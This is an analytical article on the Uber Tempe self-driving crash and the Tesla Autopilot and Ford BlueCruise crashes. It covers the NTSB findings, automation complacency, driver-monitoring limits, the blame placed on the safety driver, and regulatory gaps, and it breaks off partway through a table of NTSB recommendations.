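# What AI safety writers argue from the Uber Tempe and Tesla Autopilot crashes

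## The Uber crash in Tempe and what investigators found

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had added its own sensors and software. The software was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if it failed. She was looking down for five of the last six seconds before the crash.

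Writers on AI ethics and safety still cite this crash, often to argue more generally that the person nearest a machine takes the blame for it, that human oversight is a weak safeguard, that competition weakens safety culture, and that regulators lag. They cite it partly because a federal agency obtained the car's logs, the video of the driver and the company's internal policies, and published detailed findings. According to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019), this was the agency's first investigation of a fatal crash involving a self-driving test vehicle.

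### The NTSB and its two grades of cause

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. Congress requires it to establish the facts and probable cause of all civil aviation accidents and of certain accidents on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines, as its chairwoman, Homendy, said in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026). It can only make recommendations; it cannot write rules or license anyone, as her predecessor Sumwalt told the Senate in *Highly Automated Vehicles* (2019). It also does not investigate crimes, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, so Arizona handled the prosecution of Vasquez separately. The NTSB's report on Tempe, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), opens with a notice that the agency does not assign fault or blame. Federal law bars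 the use of any part of such a report in a civil suit for damages.

Staff investigators draft these reports, and board members vote on them. In November 2019, twenty months after the crash, the members adopted the findings, probable cause and recommendations without changes, as Eckert Seamans' *NTSB Shares Investigation Findings and Recommendations Regarding March 2018 Uber ATG Fatality* (2019) noted.

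An NTSB report divides causes into the probable cause and contributing factors, but the line between them is less clear than the terms suggest. Australia's equivalent agency, the ATSB, uses a counterfactual test. Its *Investigation report terminology* defines a contributing factor as one without which the event would probably not have happened or would probably have done less harm, or without which another contributing factor would probably not have existed. By that test, the driver's phone use and Uber's staffing decisions both qualify. The NTSB has usually separated its two categories by how close a cause was to the event. The Air Current, a trade publication on air safety, observed in January 2026 that the board's probable causes have often focused on the acts immediately before an accident and left institutional failures among the contributing factors.

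The board can include a regulator's decisions in the probable cause itself. It did so for the 2025 midair collision near Washington, citing the aviation regulator's placement of a helicopter route, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. Robert Sumwalt, who chaired the board during the Tempe case, had once objected to a draft in an air-crash case that put the pilot first, calling it "just wrong", according to Aerossurance's *NTSB Probable Causes and Bad Apples (and the Bad Apple Index)*. So the ranking in the Tempe report is a judgement by the board members, and it is probably a mistake to read it as a measure of how much each party mattered.

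### The last six seconds

A safety driver (the NTSB's term is "vehicle operator") supervises a self-driving test car. Uber required its safety drivers to monitor the road and the software, keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, take over in an emergency, and note anything unusual on a tablet. Vasquez had completed the company's three-week training.

The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The NTSB reconstructed from its logs how the software interpreted Herzberg:

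| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
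| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The sensors detected her early, but the software failed to predict her path. It predicted where an object would go from the object's past positions and a goal typical of its type. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an unknown object, which had no goal, as stationary. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history. It therefore treated a woman walking across the road as a series of new objects, each either stationary or moving up the road alongside the car, and judged none of them to be in the car's way until a second and a half before the crash.

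Fortune (2019) reported from the case files that Uber had also not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers. According to the more exact final report, the software did not assign a goal of crossing to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have projected a crossing from her speed if it had classified her as a pedestrian and kept doing so, but it never classified her as one.

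At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds it could no longer do so, and it registered an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or for a sharper onset of braking than a set limit. The car then withheld braking for one second, a step called action suppression, to give the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, or the driver time to take over. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The car did not alert the driver when the delay began.

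When the braking delay ended, 0.2 seconds remained before impact. The car was designed to brake at this point if the permitted braking could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow gently, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Most of the speed the car had lost by then was from slowing for a planned right turn at the next junction.

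Each of these rules is defensible for immature software, and the NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre can be technically reasonable. But together the rules left the driver to handle the emergency, with no warning until a fifth of a second before impact.

### Protections Uber had removed or left unused

Engineers expect software under development to fail, so the safety of a road test depends on safety redundancy, meaning extra layers of protection that still work when another layer fails. In March 2018, Uber had less redundancy than it could have had.

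The Volvo came with a factory system that warned of a collision ahead and braked if the driver did nothing. That system shut off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies told investigators that the two could not run together, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank commands from two sources. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. This was the manufacturer's own simulation and it assumed ideal sensors. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the top of the range in which the system could handle pedestrians. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, restaged the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy and found some independent support for Volvo's result. A standard XC90 either missed the dummy or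 slowed significantly before hitting it. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had moved its radars to another frequency, and Volvo's system stayed on while Uber's software was driving.

Uber had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Previously, one person sat in the driver's seat and another sat beside them with a laptop, recording what the software did. In September and October 2017, about five months before the crash, the company gave both jobs to the driver. It told investigators that a new tablet had made the recording simpler and that the change allowed it to run more test cars. The NTSB objected that a second person can spot hazards and that their presence reminds the driver to do the job. The driver also now had to look away from the road at times to use the tablet.

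A camera recorded the driver throughout every trip, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Uber said it made random spot-checks but could not document how often, and it conceded that they usually followed a report of misconduct. The checks still identified 18 drivers who had broken the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash.

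No one at the division was responsible for assessing the combined effect of these decisions. It had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The head of operations did the safety manager's job without experience in safety management. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported from the case files that instead of a plan, staff had the company's core values, including "We look for the toughest challenges, and we push". The division applied its drug-testing policy sporadically, and nobody tested Vasquez before she was hired, during her employment or after the crash. Drugs did not contribute to her part in the crash, and the NTSB cited the lapse only as a sign of how the company treated its own rules.

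The NTSB grouped these findings under safety culture, meaning the shared values, attitudes and competencies that reflect how an organisation manages risk. Here the term rests on facts an outsider can check, such as who held which job, which records existed and who reviewed the recordings.

### Why the driver was not watching

Automation complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system by its human supervisor, typically because the system seldom fails. Researchers have found it in simulated industrial control rooms, in air traffic control, in aircraft crashes and in the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, and the NTSB concluded that better automation makes its supervisor more likely to become complacent and miss a failure. A developer who improves the software can therefore also weaken the human backup.

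Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. On the night of the crash, she spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her longest glance of the trip, one lap earlier on the same stretch of Mill Avenue, lasted 26.5 seconds and passed without incident. Her last glance down began about six seconds before impact. Records from a streaming service indicate that a television programme was playing on her account for the whole trip, though she told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet.

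About 19 minutes before the crash, the software sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and Vasquez took control three seconds later. A single instance proves little, but it fits the research finding that responding to an alarm is a different task from watching for a failure that triggers no alarm.

The NTSB called the driver's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which it inferred from her conduct and from studies of other people. It also described her 26.5-second glance as deliberate. Both descriptions can be true. Complacency explains why a phone ban was likely to fail if nobody enforced it, but it doesn't settle how much to blame someone who broke the ban. The board also concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

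Tesla crashes raised a similar problem with ordinary drivers. Between May 2016 and March 2019, the NTSB investigated four crashes, three of them fatal, in which the driver had engaged Autopilot. The system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly. Sumwalt told the Senate that drivers are poor at monitoring automation and often disengage from the task, sometimes for long periods.

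### The causal finding

The probable cause in Tempe was "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the automated system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The NTSB then listed the contributing factors in this order:

1. Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risk
2. Uber's ineffective oversight of its safety drivers
3. Uber's lack of adequate mechanisms for dealing with their automation complacency
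4. Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
5. The Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing

The board attributed the three Uber factors to the company's inadequate safety culture and listed the last two separately as "further factors".

The text that the NTSB's members adopted puts the driver first among the causes, but people misremember this order. In the trade press, ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack* told readers that the investigation had identified Uber's safety culture as "the major culprit". The mistake is understandable, because the board's chairman, Sumwalt, said something similar. IndustryWeek reported that he opened the board's meeting by describing the conduct of both the software and the driver as "symptoms of a deeper problem". Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety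 Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) quotes him calling the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that had not put safety first.

Six days after the vote, the vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, filed a concurring statement. He rejected the word "accident" because accidents are unforeseeable, and called this "a crash that was predictable and avoidable" in everything except its exact time and place. Uber's training course supports his view, although he wrote after the investigation had finished, and hindsight makes events look more predictable than they were. Uber's software design left out jaywalkers, but the course used motorised dummies to rehearse encounters with pedestrians, including jaywalkers, and safety drivers told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely.

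Landsberg also wrote "Automation complacency!" about both Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat, and Uber's managers. In his account, Vasquez had made the same trip 73 times without harm and stopped watching the road, while the managers saw the tests going well and decided they could do without the second person in the car.

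## Rafaela Vasquez and the argument that operators absorb the blame

Prosecutors charged only one person over Herzberg's death. Uber settled with the family soon after the crash, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* on the Arizona State Law Journal's website. In March 2019, prosecutors in Yavapai County decided not to charge the company. They had taken the case because their colleagues in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had a potential conflict of interest. In a letter quoted in KQED's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*, they wrote that they had found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The NTSB adopted its findings on Uber's safety culture eight months later.

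Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on September 15, 2020. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reported that she pleaded guilty to endangerment on July 28, 2023, and that a judge in Phoenix sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The law journal article describes the offence as an undesignated felony, which could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. Her probation was due to end in July 2026.

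These outcomes settle little about who caused the crash. The Yavapai letter gives a prosecutor's view of the evidence, and no criminal court has ruled on Uber's conduct. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, which in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Unlike negligent homicide, it does not require proof that the defendant caused a death. Because of her plea, no jury divided responsibility between her and Uber, as one later did between a driver and Tesla.

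### The moral crumple zone

The best-known account of why blame falls on people like Vasquez is *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. The article opens with the Tempe crash, which was then under investigation.

She argues that the operator of an automated system shares control with the people who design the software, the managers who set the working conditions and the regulators who permit its use, but that responsibility has not spread in the same way. US aviation rules still make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft, even though software flies it for most of the trip, and courts have upheld this. Regulators also certify an autopilot as working correctly so long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the plane crashes after such a handover, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the pilot is the only part of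 the system that can have malfunctioned. The press and the public then blame the pilot, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the misattribution of responsibility to a person who had limited control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of an impact to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the machine. She allows that this can happen unintentionally.

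The idea grew out of *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, a Data & Society history of autopilots by Elish and Tim Hwang. It found that attention stayed on human responsibility even as automation replaced human action. Elish restated the point in *Who Is Responsible When Autonomous Systems Fail?*, a June 2020 essay. In a passage quoted by afairless (2021) in *What I Read*, she wrote that "responsibility for the flight remained focused on the figure of the pilot" while control moved to the machine.

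Elish's 2019 article draws mainly on two older accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The press blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she argues that the coverage left out the designers of the control room and the managers who had put up with a faulty filter system for weeks.

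Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up and the plane stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. French investigators listed several causes, including the plane's feedback to its crew and the crew's training. American news reports led with the pilots. Further down, they mentioned that Airbus knew of the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

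Elish also gives a counterexample. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its display told the technician that no dose had been delivered, so the technician gave another. Here the press blamed the computer, and patients and families sued the manufacturer. She draws three differences from the case:

- The Therac-25 accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already assigned fault to the manufacturer. Moral crumple zones tend to form in the first days after a highly publicised accident.
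- The technician had no sign of a malfunction apart from patients' reports of pain. The operators at Three Mile Island and the Air France pilots knew something was wrong but were badly placed to act on it.
- The Therac-25 failed to do what its designers intended. At Three Mile Island and on Flight 447, the automation largely performed as designed, and the design itself contributed to the accident.

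The Tempe crash fits the first and third conditions well. Within days, television stations were replaying footage of Vasquez looking down, and Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber "would likely not be at fault". The car's software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and it withheld braking because Uber had designed it to. The crash fits the second condition less well. The software did not warn Vasquez until it was too late, but unlike the Therac-25 technician, she could have seen the danger through the windscreen.

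Elish's article has two limits as a source on the Vasquez case. Elish had only the NTSB's preliminary report of May 2018, which came before the findings on Uber's safety culture and the full analysis of where Vasquez was looking. She also wrote about American perceptions of blame and expressly set aside theories of legal liability, though she suggested that perceptions could influence formal proceedings. Vasquez's guilty plea is consistent with that suggestion but doesn't show that perceptions influenced her case, because prosecutors had evidence against her that didn't depend on the television coverage.

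### How much control Vasquez had

If Vasquez had enough control to prevent the crash, blaming her is not a misattribution. She could take over at any moment by braking, steering or accelerating, so the question is whether a person watching the road would have seen Herzberg in time.

In the video that most people saw, Herzberg appears only about two seconds before the impact, which suggests that Vasquez had little time to react. But the NTSB warned that the camera was unlikely to show what a driver would have seen, and its investigators found visibility at the site considerably better than the recording implied. Four nights after the crash, a police officer drove the same car towards a colleague who stood at the roadside in dark clothing with a bicycle. The officer could see her when the car was 637 feet from the crash site. The test overstates how well a driver would normally see, since the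 officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for. The investigators' separate analysis of sight lines found nothing blocking Vasquez's view of Herzberg during the last 5.6 seconds before impact.

Police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it from about 44 mph in a little over 70 feet. The car was about 350 feet away when its sensors first detected Herzberg. By a rough calculation from the board's figures, a driver could have taken about 4.3 seconds to react and still stopped short of her. At 3.9 seconds before impact, with 243 feet left, a driver would have had about 2.6 seconds to react. Road engineers commonly allow drivers 2.5 seconds to notice a hazard and brake. The car did not need to stop completely, because slowing down would have given Herzberg more time to get clear.

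This supports the board's finding about an attentive driver, though it assumes that the driver recognised a figure in the turning lanes as someone about to walk into the car's path. Marc Green, a human factors specialist, disputes the finding in *Death By Uber 4*, arguing that some normal drivers would have hit the pedestrian. On his website, Visual Expert, he also criticises the police for treating Vasquez as an ordinary driver, because people who supervise automation react more slowly than people who drive. Slower reactions would leave less time to avoid the crash, but his objection applies most strongly to a supervisor who is watching the road and responds late, and Vasquez looked up about one second before the impact.

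### The phone

Uber banned phones at the wheel, and Arizona law forbids drivers from watching television images. BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) reported that the court heard Vasquez was streaming a television programme at the time of the crash.

Vasquez has given two accounts of what she was doing. She told NTSB investigators that her personal phone was in her purse, her work phone was on the passenger seat, and she was using the car's tablet just before impact. The evidence contradicts much of this. Video shows her taking a phone from her backpack before the drive and putting it at the bottom of the centre console, and the tablet recorded no input from her in the last 19 minutes. In the other account, reported by Green, she said she was communicating with Uber's base on Slack, a workplace messaging app, as part of her job.

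The camera did not show the phone, so the conclusion that she was watching the programme is an inference, though a strong one, from the streaming records and the direction of her gaze. If she was reading work messages instead, Uber would bear more of the responsibility because its messages would have distracted her, though she would still have spent a third of the drive looking down.

Green considers the dispute over what was on the screen a distraction. He asks why Vasquez felt comfortable looking away for so long, and attributes it to automation complacency after dozens of uneventful laps.

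### Uber's part in her inattention

The NTSB agreed with much of that. It found that Uber's inadequate safety culture created conditions that contributed "specifically to the vehicle operator's extended distraction". Uber had put Vasquez alone in the car, seldom checked the recordings, and designed software that gave her a fifth of a second's warning.

The phone ban was also weaker than it sounds. Instructors covered it in the first week of training and it appeared in a policy booklet, but employees didn't sign it or receive a separate copy. The official penalty for using a phone at the wheel was dismissal, but Uber retrained half of the drivers it caught. Vasquez had reason to think the company approved of her work, because she had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, partly for professionalism.

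Green therefore calls the board's choice of probable cause "nothing short of astonishing". He accepts nearly all of its analysis but rejects its conclusion. He argues that if monitoring a reliable machine predictably wears down attention, the cause lies with whoever arranged the work that way. He suspects that the board named the last person who could have prevented the crash, and that familiar errors of judgement reinforced the choice. People tend to explain conduct by character when circumstances explain it better, and a video of the final seconds doesn't show the months of decisions that led to them.

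He also notes that the software is not among the contributing factors, which all concern people and institutions. This looks like Elish's faultless machine, but the board expected unfinished software to fail, so it looked for the cause in the protections around it. The board still criticised the software's design at length in its findings.

Green's argument goes too far in two places. He says that nobody could give focused attention to the same monotonous road for 73 laps, which is surely right about unbroken attention, but a wandering mind is different from a phone that someone sets up before the trip. No one knows how Vasquez compared with the roughly 250 other safety drivers in Tempe, because Uber hardly checked. Green also attributes a supporting passage about automation complacency to the NTSB's report, but it comes from Vice Chairman Landsberg's separate statement.

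Green also asks who had the most time and knowledge to prevent the crash. He names Uber, but also Herzberg, whose behaviour he calls "probably the major cause". She could have waited for a gap in the traffic, and signs on the median told pedestrians to use the crosswalk. But the median also had a brick path that looked like a walkway, and the city replaced it with rocks after the crash. Green's test would move much of the blame from the operator to the victim, which is not what people who cite the moral crumple zone intend.

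### How people divide the blame

Elish's claim is partly psychological, and researchers have tested it with hypothetical crashes. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, described cars that killed a pedestrian while two drivers, human or machine, shared control. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both the human and the machine made errors, participants blamed the machine less.

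Beckers and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, asked whether people blame drivers less when automation makes it harder for them to take over. Participants recognised that the driver was less able to avoid the crash but still put most of the blame on the driver.

Both experiments support Elish in cases like Tempe, where the software and the driver both failed. The first also limits her argument, because people readily blamed a machine that failed alone, much as the press did with the Therac-25. An operator's visible mistake seems to draw blame away from the machine. The participants read only a few lines about an imaginary crash and saw none of the evidence that a prosecutor or a jury would see, so their answers are a better guide to first reactions than to verdicts.

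### Four senses of responsibility

Much of the argument over Vasquez treats responsibility as a fixed sum, so that anything charged to her comes off Uber's account. Porter (2025) and co-authors, who work on responsibility for AI, separate who is responsible from what they are responsible for and in what sense. They distinguish causal, role, legal and moral responsibility. Applied to Tempe, the distinctions give this:

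| Sense | Vasquez | Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Causal: whose conduct contributed to the crash | She was not watching the road | It delayed emergency braking, switched off Volvo's system and removed the second person |
| Role: whose job it was to prevent it | To watch the road and take over | To test safely and supervise its drivers |
| Legal: what the law decided | Guilty of endangerment | No criminal charge; a settlement with the family |
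| Moral: who deserves blame | She broke a rule she knew, in conditions that encouraged it | It had months to correct those conditions and did not |

The entries on moral responsibility are judgements, while the others are close to matters of record. Vasquez and Uber both appear in every row except the legal one, where only Vasquez has a conviction. Elish's argument is strongest on legal responsibility. The NTSB's final report contradicts the weaker form of the argument, in which Vasquez was a scapegoat with no real control.

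The protection that Elish describes applied in the criminal case, but it did not extend to Uber's self-driving business. Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state, and the company closed its Tempe operation in May. When it resumed testing that December, it kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. In 2020 it announced the sale of the self-driving division, for $4 billion according to BusinessLIVE.

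MIT Technology Review reported her view that regulators should examine whole systems, including the people in them, and ask whether a safety driver's job is reasonable. This proposal does not depend on Vasquez's innocence. The NTSB made a similar recommendation when it asked Arizona to require companies to have a plan for managing drivers' inattention before testing on its roads.

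## The Tesla Autopilot crashes, driver supervision and the regulators

Unlike Vasquez, who was an employee testing unfinished software, the people who died with Autopilot engaged were customers using a product they had bought. Autopilot is classed as Level 2, or partial driving automation, on the scale published by the engineering body SAE International, so the driver must supervise it throughout.

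Supervising Autopilot is close to the task Vasquez had, but without the support Uber was supposed to give her. Uber trained and filmed its safety drivers and could dismiss them. A Tesla owner has a manual and some on-screen warnings, and decides when to switch the system on. Usually nobody checks whether the owner is watching the road, so only the car can detect when they stop.

### Williston, Mountain View and Delray Beach

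On May 7, 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into the side of a semitrailer that was turning left across the highway. The impact sheared off the car's roof and killed the driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* attributes the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It cites Autopilot's design as the contributing factor, because it let the car's driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla had warned against.

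The Mountain View crash happened on March 23, 2018, five days after Herzberg's death. A Model X was approaching a left-hand exit on a California highway when Autopilot lost the lane lines, according to GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*. It followed other lines into the gore, the paved wedge between the exit and the main lanes, and then tracked the wedge's two borders much as it would track a lane. The car hit a barrier at about 71 mph without giving a collision warning or braking, and the driver did not brake or steer.

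The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* attributes the driver's lack of response to overreliance on Autopilot and to distraction, probably by a game on his phone. But its statement of probable cause begins with Autopilot steering the car into the gore "due to system limitations". The board had left the software out of its causal finding for the Tempe crash, probably because Uber's software failed to avoid a hazard, while Autopilot steered the car into one. The board also listed the Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor.

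On March 1, 2019, in Delray Beach, Florida, a Model 3 travelling at 69 mph hit a semitrailer crossing the highway at about 11 mph. As in Williston, the trailer sheared off the roof and killed the driver, Jeremy Banner. Neither he nor Autopilot braked, according to IMPO's *NTSB Blames Drivers, Tesla, Lax Regulations in Florida Crash*.

The probable cause was almost the same as in Williston, but the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* lists more contributing factors. The board faulted Tesla for failing to restrict Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. It also faulted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator that can set vehicle safety standards and oversee recalls, for having no method of checking that carmakers built in such limits.

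### What a hand on the wheel measures

At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers' attention by sensing their hands on the steering wheel. The Delray Beach crash shows the weakness of this method. Consumer Reports, citing the preliminary findings, reported that Banner switched on Autopilot 10 seconds before the crash and that the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 8 seconds. At 69 mph, a car covers about 800 feet in that time.

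A system that warned drivers the moment they loosened their grip would be unbearable, so carmakers allow a delay. The version of Ford's system that requires hands on the wheel first warns drivers after 15 seconds. With a delay that long, Banner would have hit the trailer before any warning.

A shorter delay would have helped only somewhat, because the sensor detects hands on the wheel rather than attention. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone, and an attentive driver can hold the wheel too lightly for the car to notice. The NTSB calls steering-wheel monitoring inadequate in its overview of these cases, *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

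Writers on AI safety infer more broadly that warnings and a duty to watch are weak safeguards when a system's design lets people stop watching. The three crashes give this some support, since each driver had a duty to watch the road and the system kept driving while he failed to do so. But the NTSB investigates crashes, not the occasions when a driver looks up in time and brakes. Its reports therefore show that human supervision can fail in this way, but not how often it does.

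### Ford BlueCruise and cameras that watch the driver

An obvious remedy is to monitor the driver's eyes, as Ford's BlueCruise does with a camera on the steering column. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways. In 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night, killing three people. The NTSB published its findings on March 31, 2026, in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*.

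In San Antonio, the Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph when it hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane. In Philadelphia, the Ford was travelling at 72.4 mph in a 45 mph work zone when it hit one of two stopped cars. Neither the drivers nor the systems braked or steered. In both cases, a driver just ahead had swerved around the stopped vehicle, although the driver who swerved in Philadelphia then lost control and hit the roadside barriers.

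Ford's system treated drivers as distracted only after they had looked away from the road for more than five continuous seconds. A brief glance at the road reset the timer. The San Antonio driver, probably distracted by the car's navigation screen, repeatedly looked away and glanced back only briefly. The system also could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held up between them and the road. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and was probably using a phone.

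Cameras improve on steering-wheel sensors, but they track where the eyes point, which is still only a proxy for attention. Some of these faults look fixable. The NTSB recommended that Ford's system add up short glances and recognise a phone in the driver's line of sight, but no camera would have fixed the rest of the design.

Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for stationary vehicles, because Ford feared that the car would mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars and brake for no reason. Uber had delayed emergency braking for a similar reason. Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, works up to 80 mph, but the owner's manual does not mention the 65 mph cut-off. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect the current generation to react reliably in conditions like these. So BlueCruise depended most on the driver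 when approaching a stationary vehicle at high speed, and both drivers had stopped watching.

The board still put the drivers first in both probable causes. For the San Antonio crash, it listed the system's inability to detect the stopped car as a contributing factor. For the Philadelphia crash, it listed the driver's speeding and Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limiting system properly with BlueCruise. Ford responded that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. That is compatible with the board's criticism, which was about how Ford designed the system to work.

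### Whether Autopilot makes driving safer

Tesla maintains that it tells drivers to stay attentive, which is true, and the NTSB acknowledged those warnings in its Williston findings. Tesla also maintains that Autopilot improves safety. That could be true despite these deaths, because a system that kills some people by encouraging inattention might save more by preventing other mistakes, such as drifting out of a lane.

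Comparing crashes per mile with Autopilot on against crashes per mile in all driving cannot settle this. People use such systems mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, and cars that have them usually also have automatic emergency braking, which reduces crashes by itself. A fair test would compare similar cars, drivers and roads, with the steering automation as the only difference.

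The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, came close to this in 2024 with other makes. According to the NTSB, the institute compared Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017 that had partial automation with the same or similar vehicles with only crash-avoidance features. After controlling for factors such as headlight quality and visibility, it found that the cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates. The institute concluded that these systems are mainly a convenience.

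The study is evidence against a large safety benefit, but weak evidence about Tesla. It tested older systems from other companies, and it compared cars with and without the feature, regardless of whether drivers were using it. If owners rarely turned the feature on, the study could have missed a benefit or a harm.

The missing figure for Tesla is miles driven, by road type and by whether Autopilot was on. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to make carmakers report crashes and the miles their cars covered with automation engaged. NHTSA never did so to the board's satisfaction.

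### The Florida verdict

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami weighed Tesla's argument about driver responsibility in a case over a crash in Key Largo on April 25, 2019. George McGee drove his Model S through an intersection at about 62 mph while bending down to look for a dropped phone. He hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

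The jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and awarded $42.6 million in compensatory and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash* reported that Tesla argues McGee's negligence caused the crash and the design was not defective.

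The jury put most of the responsibility on the driver, which is consistent with the view that operators take the blame. But it also made the manufacturer pay for its part, which no court did in the Tempe case.

The case is now before the Eleventh Circuit appeals court, and the verdict may be overturned. On July 9, 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse it, order a new trial, or at least cut the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, objected the same day to a legal duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". This objection arises because NHTSA has set no standard for how a partially automated car must monitor its driver, so a jury had to decide after the crash what Tesla should have built.

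### Whether the regulators lagged

After Williston, the NTSB asked carmakers to stop these systems from working in conditions they were not designed for, and to find a better way of sensing whether drivers were engaged. By September 2019 Tesla had never responded, Fortune reported, while the board rated the other carmakers' responses as acceptable. The board asked federal agencies for more, and its own classifications give the fairest short account of what happened:

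| Year | What the NTSB asked of federal agencies | Status after the March 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Check that carmakers limit where their systems work | No closure announced |
| 2017 | Define and require crash data on automation, and require reports of crashes and miles driven | Closed: unacceptable action, superseded |
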